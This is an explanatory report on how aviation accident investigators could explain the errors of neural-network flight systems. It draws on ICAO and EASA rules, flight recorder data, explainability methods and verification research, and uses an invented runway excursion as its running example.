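# Explaining the decisions of learned flight automation to accident investigators

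## How accidents are investigated and where neural networks enter aircraft

When an aircraft crashes, a specialised government body investigates to prevent future accidents. Its investigators are used to explaining machine failures, such as a cracked engine blade or a fault in autopilot software. Regulators have recently begun to approve aircraft systems that contain neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step. If such a system contributes to an accident, investigators must establish what it did and why, often months later, from whatever the aircraft recorded and the manufacturer kept.

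### Who investigates

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the common rules for investigations. Under Annex 13 to its founding convention, the purpose of an investigation is to improve safety, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it in future, according to *Understanding aircraft accident investigations* by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA approves aircraft designs and can lend investigators its technical knowledge, but it does not run investigations.

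The country where an accident occurs is responsible for investigating it. The investigating agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA) in France, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in the United Kingdom. EU Regulation 996/2010 writes the principles of ICAO Annex 13 into European law and requires each member state to keep a permanent, independent authority. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured also take part, as does the airline's home country. The BEA therefore joins many investigations abroad, because Airbus designs its airliners in France. The country of design is important when an accident involves a learned system, because the manufacturer there should hold the trained network or be able to get it from a supplier.

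Investigators first secure the site and collect evidence: flight recorders, air traffic control communications, maintenance records, and witness statements. They then work out the sequence of events and reach conclusions about causes and contributing factors, though different investigative bodies word these conclusions differently. The final report includes safety recommendations for those who can act on them, such as a regulator or the company that holds the aircraft's design approval. Annex 13 sets a 12-month target for the whole process, but major investigations usually take longer. If investigators find an urgent danger, they issue interim recommendations before the final report.

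Investigators' recommendations are not binding. For example, *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) recounts how US investigators asked for better flight recorder rules for some 30 years after the first ones of 1957, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, repeatedly declined because of the cost. The FAA changed the rules in 1987 and 1988, after a series of prominent accidents.

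### What flight recorders store

Large commercial aircraft carry two crash-protected recorders, sometimes combined in a single unit. The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' speech, radio calls and background sounds such as clicks and tones. Investigators can often use the background sounds to work out engine speed or when a system failed. The flight data recorder stores measurements from the flight. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, the recorders have to survive an impact of 3,400 g, half an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet.

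The first US rules required recorders to log altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Transport aeroplanes built for US airlines since August 2002 must record 88 parameters, and some recorders log more than 1,000. Grossi lists all 88, including the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces, the autopilot's status and modes, and the aircraft's deviation from the radio beam that marks the runway centreline.

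The list grew partly because investigators had lacked data. After two fatal Boeing 737 accidents, at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh, the NTSB asked for recorders that would capture both the crew's control inputs and how the control surfaces moved in response. With only one of these, an investigator cannot easily distinguish a pilot's action from a mechanical fault. A learned system between the sensors and the controls adds another step to this sequence.

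Recordings can also stop early. On Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after the crew reported smoke, both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before impact. Investigators then turn to other sources of data, such as ground radar and the memory chips that manufacturers fitted to individual aircraft systems for maintenance staff. These chips are not required to survive a crash, but they have helped in past investigations.

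Cockpit voice recordings have also become longer. ICAO and EASA rules now call for 25 hours of sound on commercial aircraft of 27,000 kg or more built from 2021, compared with 30 minutes on old tape units, according to *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)* on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary. These recordings are especially useful to investigators because two pilots talking through a decision leave evidence of their reasons. Software leaves no such conversation, so investigators have relied on being able to read its code.

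### Why no line of code gives the reason for a learned decision

Engineers develop conventional flight software from written requirements, and certification standards make them keep links from each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, and the warning fails to sound. An engineer can follow the link from the requirement to the condition in the code, then use the recorded altitude and gear position to determine which branch the program took. The engineer can then locate the fault, which might be a wrong altitude from a sensor, a mistyped number in the code, or a requirement that should have said 1,000 feet.

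A neural network is built differently. A hypothetical network that guides landings takes as input a colour frame from a forward camera, 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so one frame is a list of 6,220,800 numbers. The network outputs a single number, the aircraft's distance left or right of the runway centreline in metres.

Between input and output sit layers of small calculating units. Each unit takes some numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the results together with one more adjustable number *b*, and applies a fixed function *f*:

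*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation, which passes to units in the next layer. A common choice for *f* keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.4, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and *b* equal to 0.1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, and the activation is 0.7. A network that processes images may have millions of weights. Its activations, plus any memory it carries from one frame to the next, make up its internal state.

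A training program sets the network's weights. It feeds the network images for which the right answer is known, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. According to the trade magazine Avionics News (2023), engineers write rule-based software command by command, while an algorithm tunes a neural network, which is a statistical model, on millions of images.

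Suppose this network gives a wrong position. Its code consists of loops that multiply and add, and the same lines run for every image, whether the answer is right or wrong. An engineer can check each multiplication and find them all correct. The usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program also reveals little, since a single test image can run every line. The written requirement doesn't help either, because it might be an error below three metres on some very high share of approaches, and a 12-metre error could be one of the few misses it allows.

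Large conventional systems, like neural networks, can produce behaviour that nobody foresaw, especially where several of them interact, and tracing it can take a long time. Anyone with a network's weights and the exact input can work out every activation, but the engineer has no step in the calculation that stands for a reason, such as "the gear was up".

### Learned systems in aircraft by late 2026

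The clearest approved case is Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), which warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the remaining runway. It has no authority over the controls. In December 2025 Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for the system, meaning an extra set of requirements for a feature that existing rules do not cover. The system uses multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network in which each unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The networks are "frozen", so their weights no longer change. EASA approved the alerting system on Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026, according to Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026). That article mentions "Embraer-developed algorithms" but no neural networks, and ANAC's announcement did not name the aircraft model,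 so the two approvals probably, though not certainly, concern the same learned software.

A second product, a network that spots other aircraft in camera images, came close to approval. Its developer, the Zürich company Daedalean, had completed two of the four audits regulators use to follow the development of airborne software by June 2025, and expected FAA and EASA approval by the end of that year, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in December 2025 and planned to speed up military uses alongside the civil work, ASDNews (2025) reported. No announcement of the approval seems to have followed.

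Systems that steer the aircraft, or tell an autopilot where to steer, are still in trials. Daedalean and the FAA flight-tested a network that guides light aircraft to the runway as a backup to satellite navigation. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that the network recognised both runways from its training data and runways that were new to it. Airbus is working on the same function for airliners. SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) explains that Airbus' cameras and software would supply a position independent of other sources and could allow automatic landing at airports without the usual ground equipment. According to Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026), the three-year programme is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight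 of an A350 test aircraft, and the company will decide about certification and production only after that.

Some companies aim to automate the pilot's job more broadly. In July 2026 the US company Merlin landed an aircraft autonomously at the Oshkosh air show (Walsh, 2026, *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh*). In August it told investors that it had reached the third of the regulators' software audits (AIN, 2026). Merlin's system is labelled "AI-powered", but it is unclear from this how many of its functions are learned. The military has gone further, with AI agents flying the US Air Force's X-62 test jet through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). An accident involving the X-62 would go to a military inquiry, because Annex 13 covers civil aircraft.

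The general rules are still proposals. EASA published a first set in November 2025 and had yet to answer the public comments in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The first set covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in the summer extends to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The same series of guidance includes objectives for explaining a system's results to pilots in flight and to investigators afterwards. American work is at an earlier stage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government-published research report, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify machine learning in flight control and collision avoidance.

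An investigator in late 2026 would most probably meet a learned system as an adviser, with a pilot between its output and the controls. Investigators expect that to change. Crispin Orr, who became head of the AAIB in 2017, also chaired the expert group in which the heads of 44 European investigation authorities meet. In an interview from about early 2024, published by the European Civil Aviation Conference in *Air Accident and Incident Investigation Group of Experts*, Orr said that investigators were used to highly automated aircraft. Orr expected autonomous systems and machine learning to bring "a host of new challenges" in establishing why an aircraft or an air traffic system behaved as it did, but cited no accident in support.

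### An invented accident

This case is invented, but the function resembles those that Daedalean and Airbus have tested. A regional turboprop approaches a small airport at dusk. The runway is 23 metres wide and has no radio beam to mark the centreline, so the autopilot follows the landing-guidance network described above, which reads a new camera frame 20 times a second. The aircraft is exactly on the centreline, but the network's output places it 12 metres to the left.

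The autopilot steers right to cancel the reported error. The network's mistake persists from frame to frame, so the reported distance reaches zero only when the aircraft is 12 metres to the right of the true centreline. The runway's edge is 11.5 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft touches down at the edge and runs off into the grass.

Investigators recover both recorders. The data show an engaged autopilot, a turn to the right and control surfaces that moved as commanded. On the voice recording, the crew notice the drift too late. The camera passes its bench tests. Investigators trace the autopilot's code line by line and find that it did what its requirements call for when the aircraft is 12 metres left. The list of 88 parameters includes neither camera frames nor the network's activations. The investigators can therefore explain why the aircraft turned right, but not yet why the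 network's estimate of its position was wrong by 12 metres.

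## What pilots, certifiers and investigators each need explained

The 12-metre error in the invented landing poses a different problem for pilots, certifiers and investigators. The pilots had seconds to decide whether to keep the autopilot engaged. The certification authority had to decide, perhaps years earlier, whether the network was reliable enough across many runways and kinds of weather. The investigators have to explain this one landing. Each group might ask the manufacturer for an explanation, but one that helps the pilots, for example, can be useless to the investigators.

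### Three questions about one landing

On final approach, the pilots need to know what to do next. A turboprop covers roughly 60 metres a second at that stage, so a crew who notice the drift 600 metres before touchdown have about ten seconds to take over or climb away. Pilots are usually not experts in machine learning, so they need a message such as one saying that the camera's position disagrees with the satellite position by 12 metres, rather than a list of influential pixels. A wrong explanation harms them immediately, by persuading them to trust a bad estimate or by drawing their eyes away from the runway.

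Certifiers need to know whether the network will behave acceptably across its operational design domain, the conditions the developer specified for its use. They have engineering training, access to the developer's staff and data, and months or years to reach a decision. If an explanation suggests that the network relies on runway markings when it relies on the grass beside them, certifiers may approve a fault that will be present in every aircraft of the type.

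Investigators need to know why the network produced a particular output on the evening of the accident. Time is less of a problem for them, since Annex 13 allows about a year. But an investigation agency may employ nobody who has trained a neural network, and it has to learn about this one from the manufacturer, which has a stake in the findings. A wrong explanation leads to a wrong safety recommendation. If investigators blame the fading light when the cause was the narrow runway, airlines will avoid landing at dusk but keep using narrow runways, and another aircraft may run off the edge in daylight.

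Certifiers need to know how often a network makes large errors, while investigators need to know why it made one on a particular flight. An authority might accept a network that errs by more than three metres on one approach in 100,000. Investigators can expect an occasional error of that size from this rate, but the rate does not explain why it happened on the flight they are investigating.

### How EASA divides the audiences

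EASA addressed these different needs in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, but it shows companies what the agency is likely to expect. It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

EASA names four groups who need a learned system explained: its developers, certification authorities, people who use it in operation, and people who analyse afterwards what it did. Safety investigators belong to the last group, along with maintenance staff. EASA then sorts the four groups into two categories. "Operational explainability" is for end users such as flight crews. "Development and post-ops explainability" is for everyone else, because EASA thinks they all want a very detailed view of the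 system's inner workings.

EASA lists eight reasons for development and post-ops explainability, and one is to support the investigation of accidents involving an AI-based system. The others include finding the model's limits, exposing bias and supporting certification. With so many purposes, it is easy to overlook investigators. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), for example, describes EASA's scheme as having three types of explainability and assigns the post-operational type to AI governance and maintenance, without mentioning accidents.

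EASA breaks the category into numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any point in the system's life, along with their roles and the training it assumes they have. A manufacturer that sells a landing system worldwide would have to guess how much investigators in each country know about machine learning.

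Under EXP-02, the applicant should describe what each of these people needs explained, but only for needs that "support the development and learning assurance processes". Learning assurance is EASA's set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. EASA wants explanations to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting remaining bias in the model, and showing that there is no unintended behaviour.

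Strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour are mainly developers' goals. A developer pursues the first by learning which features of runway images generally change the estimate. Investigators want to know which features changed it in the frames from the accident flight, so they benefit only if the developer's method also works on a single image. Bias detection is more useful to them. If the developer had found that estimates drift on runways narrower than 30 metres, the investigators would have a strong lead. Before approval, an applicant tries to show that the system has no unintended behaviour, and the accident is evidence that it does.

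The three goals are only a minimum, so an applicant may add the investigators' question. Otherwise, EASA provides for investigators mainly through EXP-09, which covers recording data, and does not specify what explanation they should be able to draw from the recordings.

The IEEE, an international engineering society, publishes IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings, each running from level 0, no transparency, to level 5. The landing system could therefore score well for certifiers, who receive design and test documents, and poorly for investigators, who depend on what the system recorded. The standard covers all kinds of autonomous systems and is not an aviation requirement, but applying it would show a weakness that can be missed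 when certifiers and investigators are grouped together.

### Explaining the whole network or one output

Under EXP-03, the applicant should document the methods it will use to meet the needs it has identified. EASA distinguishes item-level explanations, which describe the network as a whole and apply before it receives any particular image, from output-level explanations, which account for one result after the network has produced it.

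EASA gives examples of explanation methods for networks that process images. One item-level method is to find the inputs that activate a given unit most strongly. If a unit responds most to photographs of painted white lines, an engineer may conclude that it detects lines. One output-level method is local approximation, which fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for images very close to the one in question. Another is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the result. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects them to change as research advances.

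Investigators need explanations of both a single output and the network's general behaviour, and they usually start with the single output. They want to know what in the accident frames led the network to output a position 12 metres to the left. Once they have a possible cause, such as an edge line that resembles a centreline, they need to know whether the network treats such lines the same way elsewhere. They use the answer to decide whether to recommend a change at one airport or across the fleet.

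The next four objectives concern warning signs rather than explanations in the ordinary sense. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate the level of confidence in its output. Under EXP-05, it should monitor whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain, in both "range and distribution". Suppose the landing network's domain includes runways from 20 to 60 metres wide and light levels down to dusk. The invented approach, to a 23-metre runway at dusk, passes both range checks. But narrow runways at dusk may have been very rare in the training data, and only a check on the distribution could reveal that.

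EXP-06 calls for a similar monitor on the outputs, to see whether they stay within the expected performance limits. Because the network reads 20 frames a second, a 12-metre jump between consecutive frames would mean the aircraft had moved sideways at 240 metres a second. A simple check would reject that jump but miss an error that grew slowly or was present from the first frame. EXP-07 adds a monitor on the confidence figure.

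A low-confidence warning from these monitors prompts the crew to take over, and the authority can use records of such warnings in service to see how often the network has trouble. After the accident, a monitor's result would help investigators narrow the search. If the input monitor had raised an alarm, they would ask why the aircraft kept following the network. If no monitor had raised one, they would have to find out why the network made a large error without triggering an alarm.

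### Explanations for the crew

EASA sets out eight further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-17, for explanations to end users. An explanation should be clear, relevant to the task and available at the right time. Its level of detail should suit the user's expertise and the situation, and pilots should be able to ask for more. EASA counts what pilots learn about the system in training as "latent explainability", because they can use it to work out why the system acted as it did.

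EASA accepts that explanations during flight can burden the crew. A long explanation loses its value if the crew cannot absorb it, and in a time-critical situation a real-time explanation may bring no benefit. The explanation can then come after the action. But a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies.

How much explanation the crew need depends on how much authority the system has. EASA sorts AI applications into levels and gives examples:

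| Level | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | An improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B, assistance with decisions | An assistant that proposes the best diversion | Enough to support a decision the human still makes |
| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Enough to work alongside the system without overloading the user |
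| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot in single-pilot flight | Enough to negotiate and pursue a common goal |
| 3A, supervised autonomy | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B, full autonomy | A flight with no human operator | None, since there is no end user |

The landing system probably belongs at level 2A, because the autopilot acts on the network's estimate while the pilots supervise. If an airline used the same network only to display the aircraft's position, the system might drop to 1A, where EASA sees no need for special explanations to the crew. The network could still be wrong by 12 metres, and investigators would have as much to explain in either case.

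EASA therefore scales explanations for end users largely by the system's level. It expects to need development and post-ops explainability at all levels, with the depth set mainly by the system's criticality (how serious a failure would be). At level 3B nobody aboard needs an explanation, but investigators need one more than at lower levels because they have no crew to interview and no cockpit conversation to replay.

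Under EXP-17, the last objective for explanations to the crew, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid. EASA suggests no method for this in Issue 02, and EXP-01 to EXP-09 contain no matching objective for explanations to investigators. The general definition calls for "reliable" information, which in principle covers everyone. But investigators need a validity check at least as much as the crew does, because they publish their findings and base recommendations on them.

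*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes one British attempt to apply EXP-17 in air traffic control. It concerns a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents direct the traffic. The agents show their plans in a form that controllers know, and human assessors judge them. An expert can confirm that a plan makes sense, but that does not prove that it matches the calculation behind each instruction. This approach can work where an agent has a plan to show, but the landing network gives only a distance in metres.

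### Whether one saliency map could serve all three

EASA allows applicants to reuse the methods they documented under EXP-03 when explaining decisions to end users. A manufacturer might therefore hope to satisfy pilots, certifiers and investigators with one saliency map, a picture of the runway with the influential areas highlighted.

Suppose the map for the accident frame highlights the runway's right-hand edge line. The edge is 11.5 metres from the true centreline, and the network's output placed the centreline 12 metres to the aircraft's right. Investigators would suspect that the network had treated the edge line as the centreline. They could test this, for instance by altering the line in the image and running the network again.

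The crew could do little with the same picture, because they would have to look down, work out what the coloured patch meant, and infer that the position was wrong. A simpler display could draw the network's estimated centreline over the camera image, so the crew would see at once if it didn't match the real one.

The certifier has the opposite problem, because one map describes only one image. A certifier would want maps from thousands of approaches, chosen to cover the whole operational design domain, and a way to search them for suspicious patterns. Even then, sensible-looking maps would not show how often the position is wrong.

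The manufacturer could use the same software to produce saliency maps for pilots, certifiers and investigators, but each group would need a different selection of images, presented differently. A crew display would have to pass tests with pilots under time pressure, while a map that supports an accident finding would have to show what actually influenced the network. Researchers dispute how reliably saliency maps do that.

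### Testing and proof for the certifier

An authority can approve a system without being able to explain every output, provided it has other evidence that the system is safe. EASA puts learning assurance first and considers explanation impractical without it. It also accepts that nobody may be able to open the "black box" fully, and lets applicants reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by adding safeguards around the network. Investigators do not have this alternative, because a safeguard fitted after an accident does not explain why the accident happened.

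DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, calls for tracing behaviour from requirements to code, which certifiers cannot do for a network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is developing a standard for AI, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026.

Testing shows how often a network fails. If a network makes a bad error on a share *p* of approaches, the chance that it gets through *n* independent test approaches without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than one in 100,000, a tester needs about 3/*p*, or 300,000, approaches without a bad error. Consecutive camera frames from one approach look almost alike, so they do not count as separate tests. The result also holds only if the test approaches resemble those the aircraft will later fly.

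Formal proof covers every input in a defined region, including those nobody tested. Much of the research on such proofs has used collision-avoidance systems from the ACAS X family, which advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems work. Engineers calculate a table that scores every possible advisory, such as "strong left", for each combination of distance, angle, speed and other quantities. The system chooses the advisory with the highest score. The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, far more than aircraft computers can hold, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in much less space.

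Because the inputs are few and have clear meanings, engineers can write down properties the network should have, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. A program called Reluplex then searches mathematically for any input that breaks the property, and if none exists, it has proved the property. Its developers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation needed for such proofs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

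Gopinath, Converse and colleagues turned the process around in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Instead of starting from a property that an engineer wrote, their method extracts properties from the network itself. It uses the fact that each unit with the common activation function is either on, passing a positive number forward, or off, passing zero. The unit worked out earlier, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and *b* equal to 0.1, is on whenever

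0.8*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + 0.1 > 0.

The method looks for a pattern of on and off units that always seems to accompany a particular output. A solver then tries to prove that every input with that pattern gives the same output. If it succeeds, the result is a rule. For ACAS Xu, the rule could be "for every encounter in this region, the network advises strong left". The researchers applied the method to ACAS Xu networks and to networks that read handwritten digits, and proposed using it to explain individual predictions, among other uses.

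A certifier can compare such a rule with what the system is supposed to do. An investigator can check whether the accident falls inside the region the rule covers. If it does, the rule is like the condition "the gear was up" in conventional software, which guarantees the output. The investigator still can't tell from the rule why training produced it, and several rules may cover the same encounter. For the landing network, such a rule might combine conditions on any of the 6,220,800 brightness values in a frame, so few people could read it even if a solver could prove it.

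Christensen and colleagues studied a different safeguard, a "safety net" that stores the correct table entry for every case in which the network is known to disagree with the table. The system looks for a stored entry first and uses the network only if there is none. Their networks reproduced at least 97% of the table correctly, and the stored entries handled the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The guarantee of matching the table covers the points on its grid, but real encounters can fall between them.

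After a collision or near miss, investigators could also start by comparing the system's advisory with the table's. If the two differed, the fault would lie in the network or the safety net. If they matched, investigators would look at the sensors, the crew's response or how engineers calculated the table. A camera-based landing system has no such reference, because nobody can list the correct answer for every possible image of a runway.

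These techniques have not yet made learned systems acceptable for the most critical functions. EASA will at first accept trained networks only below assurance levels A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in some applications, such as recognising runway signs.

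The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses on assurance, and explanations for different audiences are not among its guiding principles. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since responsibility stays with people. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. This distinction matters for accident investigation because the network that flew should be the one the authority approved if the system is learned, whereas investigators of a learning system would first have to establish what state the network was in on the day of the accident.

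### The approval file as a baseline for investigators

An applicant that follows EASA's objectives will produce a large file on the network before it enters service. Its purpose is to persuade the authority, but it also gives investigators a description of what normal behaviour should look like. These are the parts most relevant to the landing:

| Part of the file | EASA objectives | What investigators could check |
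|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | DA-03 | Whether the approved conditions included a 23-metre runway at dusk |
| Collection, labelling and checking of data | DM-01 to DM-07 | How many training images showed such approaches, and whether their labels gave the right position |
| Bounds on performance with new data | LM-04 | How often the developer expected errors of this size |
| Model implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-11 | Whether the network on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one the developer trained |
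| Configuration management | CM-01 | Whether the aircraft carried the approved version |
| Explanation methods | EXP-03 | Whether the same method gives different results for the accident frames and for ordinary approaches |

The file may be split between approvals. A manufacturer might first gain approval for a landing network at one group of airports and later extend it to others. EASA would then expect new work on the changed conditions and additional data, but the applicant could rely on the original documents for unchanged matters, such as the choice of network architecture. Investigators of an accident at one of the later airports might therefore need files from both approvals, possibly from two companies if the network came from a supplier.

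The operational design domain is especially useful to investigators because an approach was either inside it or outside it. If the approach was outside, they can ask why the system was operating there and why nobody stopped it. If it was inside, the applicant had presented evidence that the network would work in such conditions, and investigators can look for the weakness in that evidence. The domain does not explain how the network arrived at 12 metres in either case.

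### Where the European rules stand

Issue 02 remains the clearest public account of how EASA separates the audiences, and the agency is now turning its ideas into rules. The first set of proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025. EASA intends it to meet the requirements of the EU's general AI law, the AI Act, and to create a shared framework for aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gives the background and mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, to carry the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, explainability is among the key elements of the new framework.

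EASA took comments on the first proposal until March 2026 and had not yet released the second in September, according to AVweb. Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, dates the current phase of guidance and rulemaking to 2024–2027 in the slide deck *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on advanced automation as a proposed Issue 03 of the same concept paper. Comments closed on 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA has kept Issue 02's division between explainability for end users and a more technical kind for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators.

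The same post describes two ways of overseeing level 3 systems. A person may watch remotely and step in only when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system may replace that person. If an aircraft overseen in the second way crashed, investigators would have to explain two systems, the one that made the error and the one that failed to catch it.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised transparency as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. "Authorities" can include investigation agencies, but the questions EASA lists for authorities to ask applicants concern approval and monitoring, and none is about explaining an accident.

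The legal work has a similar emphasis. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend and the organisations affected. The lists omit Regulation 996/2010, which governs accident investigation in the EU, and investigation authorities. They do include Regulation 965/2012 on air operations, which contains the requirements for carrying flight recorders.

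## What counts as a cause in an accident report

An explanation of the landing network's 12-metre error is useful to investigators only if it supports a finding they can publish. They might want to write that the network probably mistook the runway's edge line for its centreline, and that the autopilot steered off the runway as a result. They would then need evidence that the network made this mistake that evening, and that the aircraft would otherwise have stayed on the runway. They must also decide how sure to be before writing "probably". Agencies set different standards for this, and some people in aviation prefer not to speak of causes at all.

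### Causes, probable causes and contributing factors

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants the word "causes" removed from final reports. Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) quotes Annex 13's definitions of causes and contributing factors. Causes are actions, omissions, events or conditions "which led to" the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

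Suppose investigators show that the landing network makes large errors ten times as often on narrow runways as on wide ones. The narrow runway qualifies as a contributing factor, because a wider one would have made the accident less likely. To list it as a cause, they would also need evidence that this particular error resulted from the runway's width.

Annex 13 now calls for "causes and/or contributing factors". In *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database*, Bills (2025) recounts arguing successfully for that wording at a 2008 ICAO meeting, against an NTSB spokesman who did not want to dilute the American focus on "probable cause". According to ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008), the same meeting agreed on a definition of causes under which naming one does not imply fault. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a final report's conclusions include both immediate causes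 or factors and deeper systemic ones. In the landing accident, the wrong position would be immediate and a gap in the training data would be systemic.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) manual for investigators defines probable cause as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur", and explains that the accident would not have happened without them. The definition is quoted in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), a study by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The study also quotes a 2000 review of the NTSB, which found that "probable" had no fixed meaning at the agency. The more public attention an accident drew, the more certainty people demanded, at times close to the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The reviewers also found that lawyers on all sides treated the NTSB's finding as a "roadmap to liability".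 The first fatal crash involving a neural network would draw a great deal of attention, so the NTSB might come under pressure to establish the cause with more certainty than usual.

The BEA lists factors that could explain an accident rather than naming a single probable cause. Its final report on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, sets out the succession of events and then the factors that could explain them. More recent BEA reports typically list factors that "may have contributed" to the accident. Investigators need less evidence to defend that wording than "probably caused".

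Annex 13 prescribes no method for reaching these conclusions. Bills surveyed 12 agencies, including the BEA, the NTSB and the AAIB, and found that all of them used more than one method, often in the same investigation. Seven had their own methods. ICAO's 2003 manual on writing reports, which the ATSB quotes, advises investigators to state a cause outright if they are certain and to add "probable" or "likely" if they are reasonably sure, but it gives no numerical threshold for either level of confidence.

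### How the ATSB tests a factor

The ATSB has published its method in unusual detail. The 2008 study by Michael Walker and Kym Bills explains the reasoning, and the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* gives the current definitions. Since 2008, the agency has shortened "contributing safety factor" to "contributing factor" but kept the substance. The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) are for investigators' daily work.

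The ATSB's method starts from "safety factors", meaning events or conditions that increase risk. In one example, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves ten minutes late and later hits a bus at a level crossing. A punctual train would have missed the bus. But lateness doesn't make trains more dangerous, so the investigators don't count it as a safety factor.

Investigators then test whether a suspected factor existed. The checklists suggest asking whether anyone observed it or any device recorded it, whether it left symptoms, and whether investigators can calculate it from other evidence. They also suggest asking what evidence the factor would have left, and whether investigators found it. If the flight recorder did not store the landing network's output, for example, investigators could infer from the autopilot's steering what position it had received.

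Once investigators establish that a factor existed, they test whether it influenced the outcome. They ask whether the outcome would have happened without the factor, whether a plausible mechanism connects the two, whether they have occurred together before, and whether something else explains the outcome better. They also consider timing, location and size. For instance, smoke in the cabin does not show that smoke reached the pilots. A factor that passes this test counts as a contributing factor.

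Investigators can still report a factor that existed but fails the test for influence if it matters for future safety. They consider the level of risk, whether the factor involves a new system, and what others could learn from it. When a Boeing 747 overran a runway in Bangkok in 1999, the ATSB reported that the runway had no grooves to drain water, although it did not find that this had contributed to the accident.

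Such findings now go under the heading "other factor that increased risk". It covers factors that probably did not contribute and factors whose role is unclear from the evidence, so a factor listed there may still have played a part. A gap in a network's training data could easily be listed there.

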